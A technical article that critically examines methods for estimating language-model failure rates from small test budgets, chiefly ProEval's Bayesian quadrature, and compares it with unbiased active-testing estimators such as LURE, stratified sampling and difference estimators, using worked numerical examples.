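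Running every prompt 150 times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the first five answers to predict which other prompts would fail later. Among Qwen's 4,923 prompts with no failure in the first five answers, 16% failed in the longer run. Among the tenth that the model ranked riskiest, 41% did. For Gemma, the figures were 3.8% and 7.1%. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by similarity to known failures, did nearly as well. A tester who reran only the riskiest tenth of Qwen's prompts could find a quarter of the hidden failures but would miss the rest. Broadwater and Broadwater also warn against treating failure rates among the selected prompts as rates for the whole population.

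Some of the hidden failures may be grading mistakes. The automatic judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, independently each time, a prompt that never fails would have a 78% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 answers. Such mistakes would add only about one percentage point to the overall failure rate, but they could greatly inflate the number of prompts that seem to fail.

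### What search adds to a failure rate

A search finds specific failures, often early, so an engineer learns more about what to fix than she would from a failure rate of 7% alone. On the GSM8K pool, ProEval's search found its first failure after an average of 4 tests, compared with about 12 for random picks. One of the StrategyQA-style failures was a question about whether a diesel generator can produce electricity with no fuel left. An engineer can study a case like that, look for related ones and run it again after a change.

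*ProbeLLM* (2026) groups individual failures into failure modes, meaning sets of failures with a common cause, and directs its search towards finding more modes. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) used feedback from earlier tests to look for errors in meeting assistants and found 2.5 times as many failures per test as random probing. It also produced 124 questions, which it recommends as a benchmark because the failures on them do not depend on how capable the model is.

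Search can also provide evidence about severity if the scores are graded. ProEval's experiments used only 0/1 scores, so they cannot show whether ProEval finds worse failures or just more of them. In the support assistant example, 200 random tests would probably miss the worst failure, which is letting a stranger into an account. If a search finds that failure even once, it proves that the assistant can fail this badly, however rare such requests are. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the assistant can't, because the surrogate may have predicted a pass on the inputs that fail.

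## What happened when Bayesian quadrature was tried on language models

Huang and colleagues also used ProEval to estimate failure rates. They tried it on 16 models and nine benchmarks, running 1% of each benchmark's questions. When they had earlier models' results on the same questions, ProEval's average error was about half that of random sampling. Most of this gain came from the earlier results, and a smaller part from choosing which questions to run.

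### The benchmarks and the budget

Five of the benchmarks have questions with known answers: the maths sets GSM8K and SVAMP, StrategyQA, GQA (questions about images) and the professional law part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On the other four (ToxicChat, Jigsaw, DICES and DIVE), the model judges whether a text or image is toxic or unsafe, and it fails when its judgment differs from the human label. Two models could not process images, so there are 140 combinations of model and benchmark.

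One percent of a benchmark is only 20 tests for GQA, the largest, and 7 for SVAMP, the smallest. With 7 tests, a plain average can only be 0%, 14.3%, 28.6% and so on. The errors in the paper imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on about 4.1% of SVAMP, so random sampling could never get closer than about 4.1 points to the true rate. The average error of random sampling over five runs was 6.5 points, which is worse than guessing a failure rate of 0% without running any tests.

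### Two ways to build the prior

Score features take both parts of the prior from earlier models' results. Let yᵢⱼ be the score of earlier model i on question xⱼ, and let N be the number of earlier models. Then

μ(xⱼ) = (1/N) × Σᵢ yᵢⱼ

k(xⱼ, xₗ) = 1/(N − 1) × Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − μ(xⱼ)) (yᵢₗ − μ(xₗ))

The prior mean for a question is the share of earlier models that failed it. Two questions have a positive covariance if the same models tend to fail both. Suppose two of five earlier models failed both question 1 and question 2, and the other three passed both. The prior mean is 0.4 for each question, and the covariance is (2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²)/4 = 0.30, which is also the variance of each question. Under the surrogate, a new model's scores on the two questions are therefore always equal, although five models are weak evidence for this.

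Prompt features don't require earlier results on the same questions. They are embeddings from an OpenAI model, and the kernel treats scores on questions with similar embeddings as correlated. In the *tuned* version, a small neural network first adjusts the embeddings to make the surrogate fit earlier models' results as well as possible. The *untuned* version uses the embeddings as they are.

The surrogate's predictions can be wrong if the earlier models fail on different questions from the new one. To select suitable models, Huang and colleagues take every model's results on the other benchmarks, compress them to a few numbers per model, and sort the models into clusters with a Gaussian mixture model. The prior then uses only the models in the new model's cluster. If there are fewer than three, ProEval is supposed to *abstain*, giving no estimate.

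This selection needs many earlier results from the model under test. To estimate a failure rate on SVAMP from 7 tests, the tester must already have run the model on the other eight benchmarks, which contain 12,456 questions. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried a "new model" setting, in which the model has no earlier results and the prior uses all the other models.

### Separating the prior from the choice of tests

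The table shows the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percentage points. "Chosen" means that integral variance reduction picked the inputs.

| Benchmark | Tests | Random sampling | Score features, random inputs | Score features, chosen inputs | Untuned prompt features, chosen inputs | Tuned prompt features, chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 15 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
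| DIVE | 15 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| GQA | 20 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 7.9 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Jigsaw | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| MMLU law | 15 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| StrategyQA | 16 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| SVAMP | 7 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| ToxicChat | 15 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 9.9 |
| Average | | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 7.3 |

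With score features, the Bayesian quadrature estimate was more accurate than random sampling on all nine benchmarks, even when its inputs were drawn at random. Choosing the inputs improved it further on seven. Average error fell by 5.2 points, 4.1 from using the earlier results and 1.2 from choosing the inputs (the parts don't sum to the total because of rounding).

The errors for random inputs are averages over five runs. With chosen inputs, the procedure is deterministic, so each error comes from a single estimate, and a very small one such as 0.2 may be partly luck. It is therefore safer to average over many models. Here are the average errors over all 140 combinations:

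| Estimate based on | Random inputs | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 7.5 | – |
| Score features | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Untuned prompt features | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Tuned prompt features | 5.8 | 6.9 |

ProEval beat random sampling in 116 of the 140 combinations when it used score features and chosen inputs. The gain was smaller than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about two-thirds of it came from the earlier results.

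The comparison also included four active-testing methods, which choose inputs with unequal probabilities and then reweight the results. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their average errors ranged from 7.1 to 8.1 points, slightly worse than random sampling. These results are only weak evidence of how the methods perform with larger budgets.

*CELEUS* (2026), a method for estimating model performance with guaranteed confidence intervals, measures the benefits of better predictions and better test selection separately. Its experiment used artificial surrogates and selection rules of known quality, and counted the tests needed to reach a fixed interval width on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and on MMLU. Going from uninformative to good predictions cut the number of tests by 77% to 84% on SST-2 and by 45% to 77% on MMLU. Going from the worst to the best selection rule cut it by 33% to 52% on SST-2 and by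 20% to 67% on MMLU, so better predictions usually helped more.

### Results with prompt features

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, untuned prompt features with chosen inputs did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks. With random inputs, they did worse on eight, although their average error was slightly lower, at 9.2 points. Tuned features with chosen inputs did worse than random sampling on five benchmarks and had an average error of 7.3 points. With random inputs, their average error was 5.6 points.

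Untuned features did much better on most other models than on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With chosen inputs, they beat random sampling in 94 of all 140 combinations. The prior mean may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues report identical errors for untuned features on Gemini 2.5 Flash in two places, but they say in one that the prior mean came from similar earlier models and in the other that it was neutral. A neutral prior would have made the task harder.

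Choosing inputs hardly helped with untuned features and made results worse with tuned ones. If the kernel is wrong, the questions that seem most representative of the pool may not be representative, and integral variance reduction doesn't use the scores that could reveal this.

Prompt features are the only option for a new benchmark on which no model has been tested. The untuned version beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but its average error was slightly higher, at 7.1 points, because it was off by 26 points on DICES. The tuned version beat random sampling on four, with an average error of 7.3 points. In the new-model setting, tuned prompt features had an average error of 6.1 points, while score features averaged only 1.9 and still beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. So for Gemini 2.5 Flash, score features worked almost as well without the clusters.

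Better embeddings may help. With 50 tests on StrategyQA, Bayesian quadrature's average error ranged from 9.0 points with the weakest of four embedding models to 4.3 with the best. It was 6.5 with the model used in the main experiments. But if the failure rate is 17.3%, as estimated from random picks in the failure search, the average error with 50 random tests would also be about 4.3 points.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues combined each question's embedding with an embedding of the tested model's written reasoning. This lowered the average error over seven benchmarks from 9.4 to 6.5 points. The tester must still run the model on every question in the pool to get its reasoning, so this approach reduces only the grading. In a preliminary test, using results from the text dataset DICES reduced the error on the image dataset DIVE from 11.1 to 5.5 points after 15 tests.

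### The claim of 8 to 65 times fewer tests

In their lay summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Huang and colleagues say that ProEval needs up to 65 times fewer questions than other methods. The range, 8 to 65 times, comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks. They count the smallest number of questions at which an estimate comes within 1 percentage point of the true rate.

A tester who doesn't know the true rate cannot tell when this happens, and it can happen by chance. Suppose the true failure rate is 20%. A random sample of five tests has a 41% chance of containing exactly one failure, which makes the estimate exactly right. The sixth test then moves the estimate at least 3 points away, whether it passes or fails. The standard error after five tests is 18 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600 tests.

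The count also puts plain averages at a disadvantage when failures are rare. If the true rate is 4.1%, the average of fewer than 20 tests can't be within 1 point of it, but a surrogate can start close to the right answer. With score features, ProEval often needed only one or two tests to get within 1 point, so its starting estimate must have been nearly right. The tables don't include results for the prior before any tests, so they don't show how much the tests added.

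Comparing errors at the same budget is more useful. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, random sampling's average error was 4.4 times ProEval's, so it would need about 19 times as many tests to match ProEval. Over all 140 combinations, ProEval's average error was about half that of random sampling, which would need about four times as many tests to match it.

In practice, the tester has to rely on the surrogate's uncertainty estimate. Huang and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its appendix, how often ProEval's intervals contain the true rate. This is a serious gap because, with score features from 15 earlier models, the estimated uncertainty can be close to zero after 14 tests. Eight of the nine budgets were between 13 and 20 tests, yet the average error was 3.8 points and the largest was 29.8.

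### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that ProEval's estimate with score features is "unbiased and bounded", assuming that the score functions of the earlier models and the new one are independent draws from the same Gaussian process. The main step of the proof comes from *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021), which makes the same assumption.

"Unbiased" refers to an average over such draws. If a tester knew the shared prior exactly, she could calculate an ideal estimate from her results. By the theorem, ProEval's estimate, which uses a prior learned from N models, equals this ideal estimate on average. It can still be wrong in the same direction every time for a particular model, whereas random sampling is unbiased for each model separately. For example, suppose half of all models fail 10% of the time and half fail 30% of the time. An estimate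 of 20% for every model has no bias on average, but it is off by 10 points for each one.

The theorem also limits how far ProEval's estimate can be from the ideal one. With n tests and a pool of M questions, the difference is at most

√( 4Mc / ((N − n − 2)δ) ) × √(κ + σ²)

with c = n + 1 + 2√(n log(4M/δ)) + 2 log(4M/δ) − 2/N

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails, κ is an upper limit on the prior variance of a score, and σ² is the noise variance. For SVAMP, with N = 15, n = 7, M = 700 and δ = 0.05, and assuming κ + σ² = 0.16, the bound is 266, which is uninformative because failure rates lie between 0 and 1. On the other eight benchmarks, n is at least 13, so N − n − 2 is zero or negative and the theorem gives no bound.

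The limit for SVAMP drops below 1 only with more than about 420,000 earlier models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of earlier models has to grow faster than the number of questions. They suggest that developers may have enough, because each version of a model saved during training counts as one. But versions from the same training run are very similar, so they are hardly independent.

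To support the shared prior, Huang and colleagues show that questions form blocks on which five models tend to succeed or fail together. They left out questions on which all five models agreed, then plotted the 25 with the highest average covariance and the 25 with the lowest. Only 30 patterns of passes and failures are possible on such questions, so sorting them this way could produce blocks even if the models failed independently. Their appendix has better evidence, because every pair of models had positively correlated results on StrategyQA and SVAMP. This shows that hard questions tend to be hard for all the models, but not that a single Gaussian process describes the models.

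### Failures that no earlier model has shown

Score features also limit which failures the surrogate can represent. Let dᵢ be the list of differences between earlier model i's scores and the average scores, with one entry per question. The full kernel matrix is

K = 1/(N − 1) × (d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + d_N d_Nᵀ)

Each term has rank 1, meaning it describes only one pattern of variation across the questions, so the sum has rank at most N. The differences add up to zero on every question, which lowers this limit to N − 1. With 15 earlier models, the rank is at most 14, even if the benchmark has 1,500 questions.

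After any number of tests, its predictions for the whole pool have the form

μ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_N d_N

The tests change only the numbers a₁ to a_N, so the surrogate cannot learn the new model's pattern of failures unless some weighted sum of the earlier models' differences can produce it. *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* describes the same restriction when there are fewer training functions than inputs.

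Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions includes 50 in Welsh, and the new model fails all 50 although every earlier model passed them all. Every dᵢ is zero on these questions, so the surrogate predicts a score of zero for each one with no uncertainty. If the tester runs a Welsh question, the surrogate models the failure as noise and still predicts zero, even for that question. The estimate will be 5 points too low however many Welsh questions she runs, unless errors elsewhere cancel this out. A random sample of 50 questions would have more than a 90% chance of including at least one Welsh question, and the plain average would count its failure.

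In some of ProEval's results, the tests seem to have had no effect on the estimate. On DICES, its estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 11.7 points whether the inputs were random or chosen, and rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 didn't change the error. This would happen if the prior came from a single earlier model, or from several that agreed on every question, because all the differences would then be zero and no test result could change the estimate.

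Prompt features don't have this limit, because their kernel allows patterns that no earlier model has shown. They were less accurate on average here, so a tester has to weigh the lower accuracy against the risk of a new kind of failure.

### When earlier models mislead

*Negative transfer* means that earlier data makes an estimate worse. The clearest case is Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K. With score features and chosen inputs, ProEval's estimate was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Gemma 3 12B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 3 32B were all outliers when Huang and colleagues clustered models by their SVAMP results. ProEval had about the same average error as random sampling for Gemma 3 12B and a slightly larger one for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Qwen 3 32B, its average error was 1.6 points, compared with 7.9 for random sampling, so being an outlier on one benchmark does not always lead to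 a bad estimate.

Another experiment used only two earlier models to build the prior for GSM8K, and tried every pair. The worst pairs had errors up to 100 times larger than those of the best pairs, and the best pair depended on the model being tested. The ratio is this large partly because the lowest errors were so small. A tester cannot find the best pair without knowing the true rate.

They then compared ways of selecting earlier models in 78 combinations of model and benchmark, with 20 tests each:

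| Earlier models used | Estimates given | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the model being tested | 78 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Those in the same cluster | 78 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Same cluster, abstaining if fewer than three | 61 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The 17 cases in which ProEval abstained would have had an average error of 8.2 points, so the rule catches many bad estimates. But using all the other models, without ever abstaining, gave almost the same average error as ProEval had on the cases it did estimate. A stricter rule used all the other models but abstained unless at least one had results strongly correlated with the new model's. This reduced the average error to 1.7 points but gave no estimate in 42 of the 78 cases.

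Huang and colleagues regard the strong prior as a core advantage of their method. They argue that without it the surrogate would have to learn everything from expensive tests, and that ProEval can abstain when it lacks suitable earlier models. The results support the first argument, since score features cut the average error even with random inputs. The second argument is weaker because the abstention rule compares models on other benchmarks, so it cannot detect a model that behaves like its cluster there but fails differently from it on the benchmark being tested.

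### Evidence from other studies

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of ProEval's estimates, but other studies have tested closely related methods. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from a small part of it, using 19 benchmarks. One simple method, which draws a random sample of questions and fits a regression to predict the rest, beat most of the others, and this led them to question the need for careful selection. ProEval with score features and random inputs is very similar to this method, because a Gaussian process with a linear kernel is a form of regression on the earlier models' scores.

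All 11 methods depended on similarity between models. Zhang and colleagues found that few methods beat the average of a random sample when the new model was stronger than the models used to build the predictions. A method they developed, which corrects the predictions with the sampled results, consistently beat the sample average, even for stronger models, but they describe its gains as generally modest. ProEval's experiments did not properly test predictions for stronger new models, because the "earlier" models could be newer than the one being tested. For example, the prior for Gemini 2.5 Flash could include results from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

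*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts the scores of 27 models on whole benchmarks, not on individual questions. Each prediction uses only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own benchmark scores. The typical error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Adding known scores for the new model helped more than adding earlier models. Part of the fall is automatic because the calculation counts each known score as having zero error. For a model with 21 scores, 10 of them known, the median error is the smallest of the 11 errors on the unknown scores.

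Testers can also use Bayesian methods without assuming any similarity between prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* gives each prompt its own independent prior, so a result on one prompt never changes the prediction for another. In four case studies, including tests of agents, its method needed fewer runs than an even split across the prompts. It saves runs by choosing which prompts to repeat, so it cannot estimate performance on a large benchmark from 1% of the questions, which ProEval tries to do.

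## Estimators that stay unbiased when the surrogate is wrong

In Bayesian quadrature, errors in the surrogate's predictions become errors in the estimated failure rate, as in the example with 50 Welsh questions. In *active testing*, the surrogate only sets the probability of choosing each input. The tester draws inputs at random with those probabilities, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A bad surrogate makes the estimate noisier, but the average estimate over repeated draws still equals the pool's true failure rate.

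Suppose a surrogate sorts a pool of 100,000 prompts into 20,000 risky ones, of which 48% fail, and 80,000 safe ones, of which 0.5% fail. The pool's failure rate S is 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.005, or 10%. With 100 random tests, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points. The methods below reduce it by different amounts.

### Weighting results by selection probability

As before, importance weighting divides each score by M q(x), where q(x) is the probability of choosing input x. With n independent draws, the variance of the resulting average is

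(1/n) × [ (1/M²) × Σⱼ f(xⱼ)² / q(xⱼ) − S² ]

This is zero if q(x) = f(x) / (M S), because every weighted result then equals S and a single test gives the exact answer. The tester can't use these ideal probabilities because she would need to know every score in advance. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) approximate them with a surrogate, and warn that a poor choice of q can give a higher variance than random sampling.

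With 0/1 scores and a predicted failure chance r(x), the expected variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to √r(x). In the example, a risky prompt should be about ten times as likely to be picked as a safe one, which puts about 71 of the 100 tests in the risky group and lowers the standard error to 1.7 points.

### The LURE estimator

Independent draws can pick the same input twice, which wastes a test if the system always gives the same answer. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, avoids repeats. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth introduced it in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). If qₜ is the probability with which the tester chose her t-th input from those she had not yet tested, the estimate is

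estimate of S = (1/n) × Σₜ vₜ f(xₜ)

vₜ = 1 + (M − n)/(M − t) × [ 1/((M − t + 1) qₜ) − 1 ]

Before test t, M − t + 1 inputs remain. If they are all equally likely to be chosen, the term in square brackets is zero and the weight is 1. An input whose probability of being chosen was below 1/(M − t + 1) gets a weight above 1, and one whose probability was higher gets a weight below 1. If the tester runs the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact.

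The weights can become very large. Suppose she runs 100 tests from a pool of 1,000, and the surrogate gives one prompt such a low chance of failing that its selection probability is only 0.00001, a hundredth of an equal share. If she draws that prompt first, its weight is 1 + (900/999) × 99, or 90.2. If the system then fails on it, that one failure adds 90 percentage points to her estimate. The chance of drawing this prompt in 100 tests is only about 0.1%. In the other runs she misses the failure, and her estimate is on average 0.1 points too low. Because she runs the test only once, she can't rely on these errors balancing out, which would take thousands of repetitions.

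The usual remedy is to mix the surrogate's probabilities with equal ones. If half of the total probability is spread equally, no weight can exceed 2. In the Welsh example, suppose the model fails only the 50 Welsh questions out of 1,000, and the surrogate assigns them no probability. A run of 100 tests will still include two or three of them on average, each counting almost double, so the estimate averages the correct 5%. The bad surrogate does make the estimate less precise, with a standard error of 3.0 points compared with 2.1 for random sampling.

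### Dividing the tests between groups

Stratified sampling avoids extreme weights on single inputs. The tester splits the pool into groups before she starts, draws a random sample from each and combines the observed failure rates according to the groups' sizes:

estimate of S = Σₕ (Mₕ/M) × (failures in group h / nₕ)

Mₕ is the number of inputs in group h and nₕ is the number she tests. This estimate is unbiased for any grouping, even if a useless surrogate produces groups that are all alike, as long as every group gets at least one test.

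*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides the tests so that the variance is as small as possible. Each group's share is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its scores:

nₕ ∝ Mₕ σₕ

For 0/1 scores, σₕ is √(s(1 − s)), where s is the group's failure rate. In the example, σₕ is 0.50 for the risky prompts and 0.07 for the safe ones. Multiplying each by its group's size gives about 10,000 and 5,600, so the risky group gets 64 tests and the safe group 36. The standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 if the tester had divided the tests by group size alone, 20 to 80.

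Integral variance reduction leads to nearly the same split if the surrogate treats each group as having an unknown average failure rate, with independent variation of size σₕ around it. The two methods differ most when the surrogate wrongly assigns no uncertainty to some prompts, as ProEval's can for prompts that every earlier model passed. If these are the safe prompts, Bayesian quadrature runs all 100 tests on the risky group and takes the safe group's failure rate of zero from the prior, whereas a stratified estimate always needs results from both groups.

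Suppose 5% of the safe prompts actually fail, so S is 13.6%. With the 64–36 split, the stratified estimate still averages 13.6%. Its standard error rises to 3.2 points, slightly below the 3.4 for random sampling. The Bayesian estimate averages about 9.6%, and more tests of risky prompts will not correct it.

Stratified sampling can still give a standard error that is too low. If 0.5% of the safe prompts fail, 36 tests of them have an 83% chance of finding no failures. The observed standard deviation in that group is then zero, and the tester reports a standard error of about 1.2 points instead of 1.6.

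### Correcting the surrogate's average

The *difference estimator* uses the surrogate's predictions and then measures how wrong they are. The tester averages the predictions over the whole pool, runs a random sample, and adds the average prediction error in that sample:

estimate of S = (1/M) × Σⱼ μ(xⱼ) + (1/n) × Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − μ(xᵢ)]

If the surrogate's predicted scores are 5 points too low on average, the second term adds back 5 points on average. The sampling error now depends on how much the prediction errors vary rather than how much the scores vary.

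With a failure rate of 10%, a 0/1 score has a variance of 0.09. If the surrogate explains 40% of that variance, the prediction errors have a variance of 0.054. With 100 tests, the standard error falls from 3.0 percentage points to √(0.054/100), or 2.3 percentage points. Random sampling alone would need 100/0.6, or about 167 tests, to match that precision.

A surrogate that predicts 0.48 for each risky prompt and 0.005 for each safe one explains 40% of the variance. Suppose the random sample contains 25 risky prompts, of which 12 fail, and 75 safe prompts, which all pass. The plain average is 12%, which is too high because the sample has five more risky prompts than expected. The surrogate predicted 12.4 failures in this sample, so the average error (outcome minus prediction) is −0.4 percentage points. Adding this to the surrogate's average prediction over all prompts, 10%, gives a corrected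 estimate of 9.6%.

The tester must finalize the predictions before she sees the results she compares them with. A noiseless Gaussian process matches every score it was fitted to, so if she used the same tests for fitting and correction, the correction would be zero and she would get the Bayesian quadrature estimate.

Bad predictions can also make the difference estimator worse than a plain average. If the predictions in the example had the same spread but no relation to the scores, the standard error would be 3.5 points. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by multiplying the predictions by a number λ. With the best λ, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. If the predictions and the scores vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance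 when ρ is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 does when ρ is above 0.25.

Their method, PPAT, combines this correction with LURE:

estimate of S = (1/n) × Σₜ vₜ [f(xₜ) − λ(μ(xₜ) − μ̄)]

where μ̄ is the average prediction over the pool. PPAT favours inputs on which the term in square brackets is likely to be far from zero. A closely related design weights the prediction errors themselves and favours inputs whose predictions are likely to be furthest off. The table compares the methods on the pool of 100,000 prompts, assuming that the surrogate knows both groups' failure rates.

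| Method, with 100 tests | Standard error in points | Random tests needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.0 | 100 |
| Difference estimator, random inputs | 2.3 | 167 |
| Stratified, tests divided by group size | 2.3 | 167 |
| Importance weighting | 1.7 | 321 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 1.6 | 368 |
| Difference estimator, inputs with the largest expected errors favoured | 1.6 | 368 |

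### Experiments with language models

The gains in real experiments are usually smaller, because surrogates predict failures less well than this. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* applied LURE to text classification with two sizes of Llama 2 and a small Gemma 3 model. The surrogate was a language model that saw a few labelled examples in its prompt and was never updated. On four datasets, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, which would need about one and a half times as many tests to match it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even when the model under test had 70 billion.

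These experiments measured logarithmic loss, not 0/1 scores. Logarithmic loss becomes very large when a model is confident and wrong, so a few inputs can dominate the average. Finding those inputs can therefore improve the estimate more than it would with 0/1 scores.

In one combination, a 70-billion-parameter surrogate gave poor estimates for a model of the same size on the film reviews in SST-2 because some reviews were mislabeled. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75% had the wrong label, and the problem disappeared after the researchers removed 136 high-loss reviews. The surrogate had probably been confident in the correct answers, so the mislabeled reviews had low selection probabilities and therefore large weights as well as large losses.

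LURE has been less reliable for models that write out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of LURE on four benchmarks with 100 tests each, and neither beat random sampling on any of them. They attribute this to the weights, which become large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model.

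They therefore turned to stratified sampling. A smaller model answers every question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten agree form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size. The method can't know σₕ before testing, so it uses the small model's consistency instead:

nₕ ∝ Mₕ × [ √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75 ]

Here pₕ is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The square root is at most 0.5 and is added to the constant 0.75, so no group can get more than 1.67 times as many tests per question as another. This limit protects the estimate if the small model is wrong about which questions are easy.

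With 70 tests, the method's squared error was up to 28% lower than that of random sampling. The table shows how many tests each method needed to reach the same squared error.

| Benchmark | Random sampling | Approximate Neyman allocation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

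The method saved 22.9% of the labels on average. The small model must answer every question in the pool ten times, so the method is most useful when expert labels are the main cost. On MMLU-Redux, allocating tests by group size alone gave a squared error 91.4% as large as random sampling's. The figure was 83.7% for the approximate rule and 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. At 100 tests, the approximate rule did better than Neyman allocation with the true values, which suggests that differences of a few percentage points are noise.

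*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) kept LURE but changed the task. GPT-4o turns each multiple-choice question into a statement, using the answer that the tested model ranks second. The model then judges whether the statement is true, and its uncertainty determines the probability of selecting that question. With Llama 3.1 8B on three question sets, the best of nine selection rules had an average squared error about 40% lower than that of random sampling. Only two of the nine rules beat random sampling overall, so choosing the best one after seeing the results overstates the improvement a tester should expect.

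In that study, choosing questions by the model's raw entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, produced almost twice the squared error of random sampling. When the model is 99% sure of its judgement, the entropy is about a twelfth of its maximum, so the question is less likely to be chosen and a mistake on it gets a large weight. The paper says its best rule gives less priority to confident judgements, but the printed formula gives them more. The formula also leaves every question with a reasonable chance of selection, which may be why the rule worked.

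Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested PPAT on four tabular datasets and two image-classification tasks, but not on language models. With budgets of up to 500 labels, PPAT nearly always had a lower median squared error than random sampling or LURE. On the image tasks, LURE did worse than random sampling, apparently because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) describes the closest unbiased counterpart to ProEval for language models. This method too learns from earlier models' results, but it draws questions at random, with probabilities that depend partly on how much each question should reduce the uncertainty about the average. It then corrects the predictions with weighted errors. In the best case, its intervals were as narrow as those from five times as many random tests.

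*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that never repeats a question. On two collections of language-model benchmarks, each with about 2,200 models tested, it was more efficient than both random sampling and the difference estimator with random inputs at every budget from 2.5% to 25% of the questions. The results on other kinds of data were mixed. Random sampling was more efficient at every budget on a survey about online scams and on a set of chemical compounds tested against HIV. The method updates its predictions after each result, and on these datasets the updates tended to make the predictions worse.

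### Unbiased estimates with unreliable intervals

An unbiased estimate can still come with an interval that is much too narrow. The same experiments included 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. At the smallest budget, about 3,560 tests, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 65% of the time with the new method and 63% with PPAT, compared with 92% with random sampling.

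The initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so the adaptive methods rarely chose them. Wu and colleagues suspect that runs without any of these frauds produced both a low estimate and a small standard error. Including one would have raised both. The same problem arises with the 36 safe prompts that all pass, and methods built for very rare failures have to handle it directly.

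These intervals are valid only when the number of tests is large. Wu, Nair and Candès also calculated a simple interval that is valid for any number of tests. With 1,200 tests, its margin was 157 percentage points on either side, so it included every possible failure rate.

### When a biased estimate is more accurate

An estimator's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. More tests reduce the variance, but they reduce the bias only if the surrogate is updated with their results. A biased estimator can therefore have a lower error than an unbiased one when the budget is small, but a higher error when it is large.

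Suppose a model-based estimate for the two-group pool assumes that safe prompts never fail, and all the tests go to the risky group. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points. The stratified estimate keeps the 64–36 split throughout.

| Safe prompts that really fail | Tests | Random sampling | Stratified | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
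| 0.5% | 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 4.0 |

With 20 tests, the model-based estimate is the most accurate even when it underestimates the failure rate by 4 percentage points, because the other estimates vary by more than that from sample to sample. With 2,000 tests, the same bias makes the model-based estimate's error more than five times as large as the others'. If the bias is 0.4 points, the model-based estimate is more accurate than random sampling up to about 5,000 tests, and more accurate than the stratified estimate up to about 900.

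An estimate with a constant bias b and almost no variance beats random sampling when n is below roughly S(1 − S)/b². With a failure rate of 10%, a bias of 3 percentage points is acceptable up to about 100 tests, and a bias of 1 point up to about 900.

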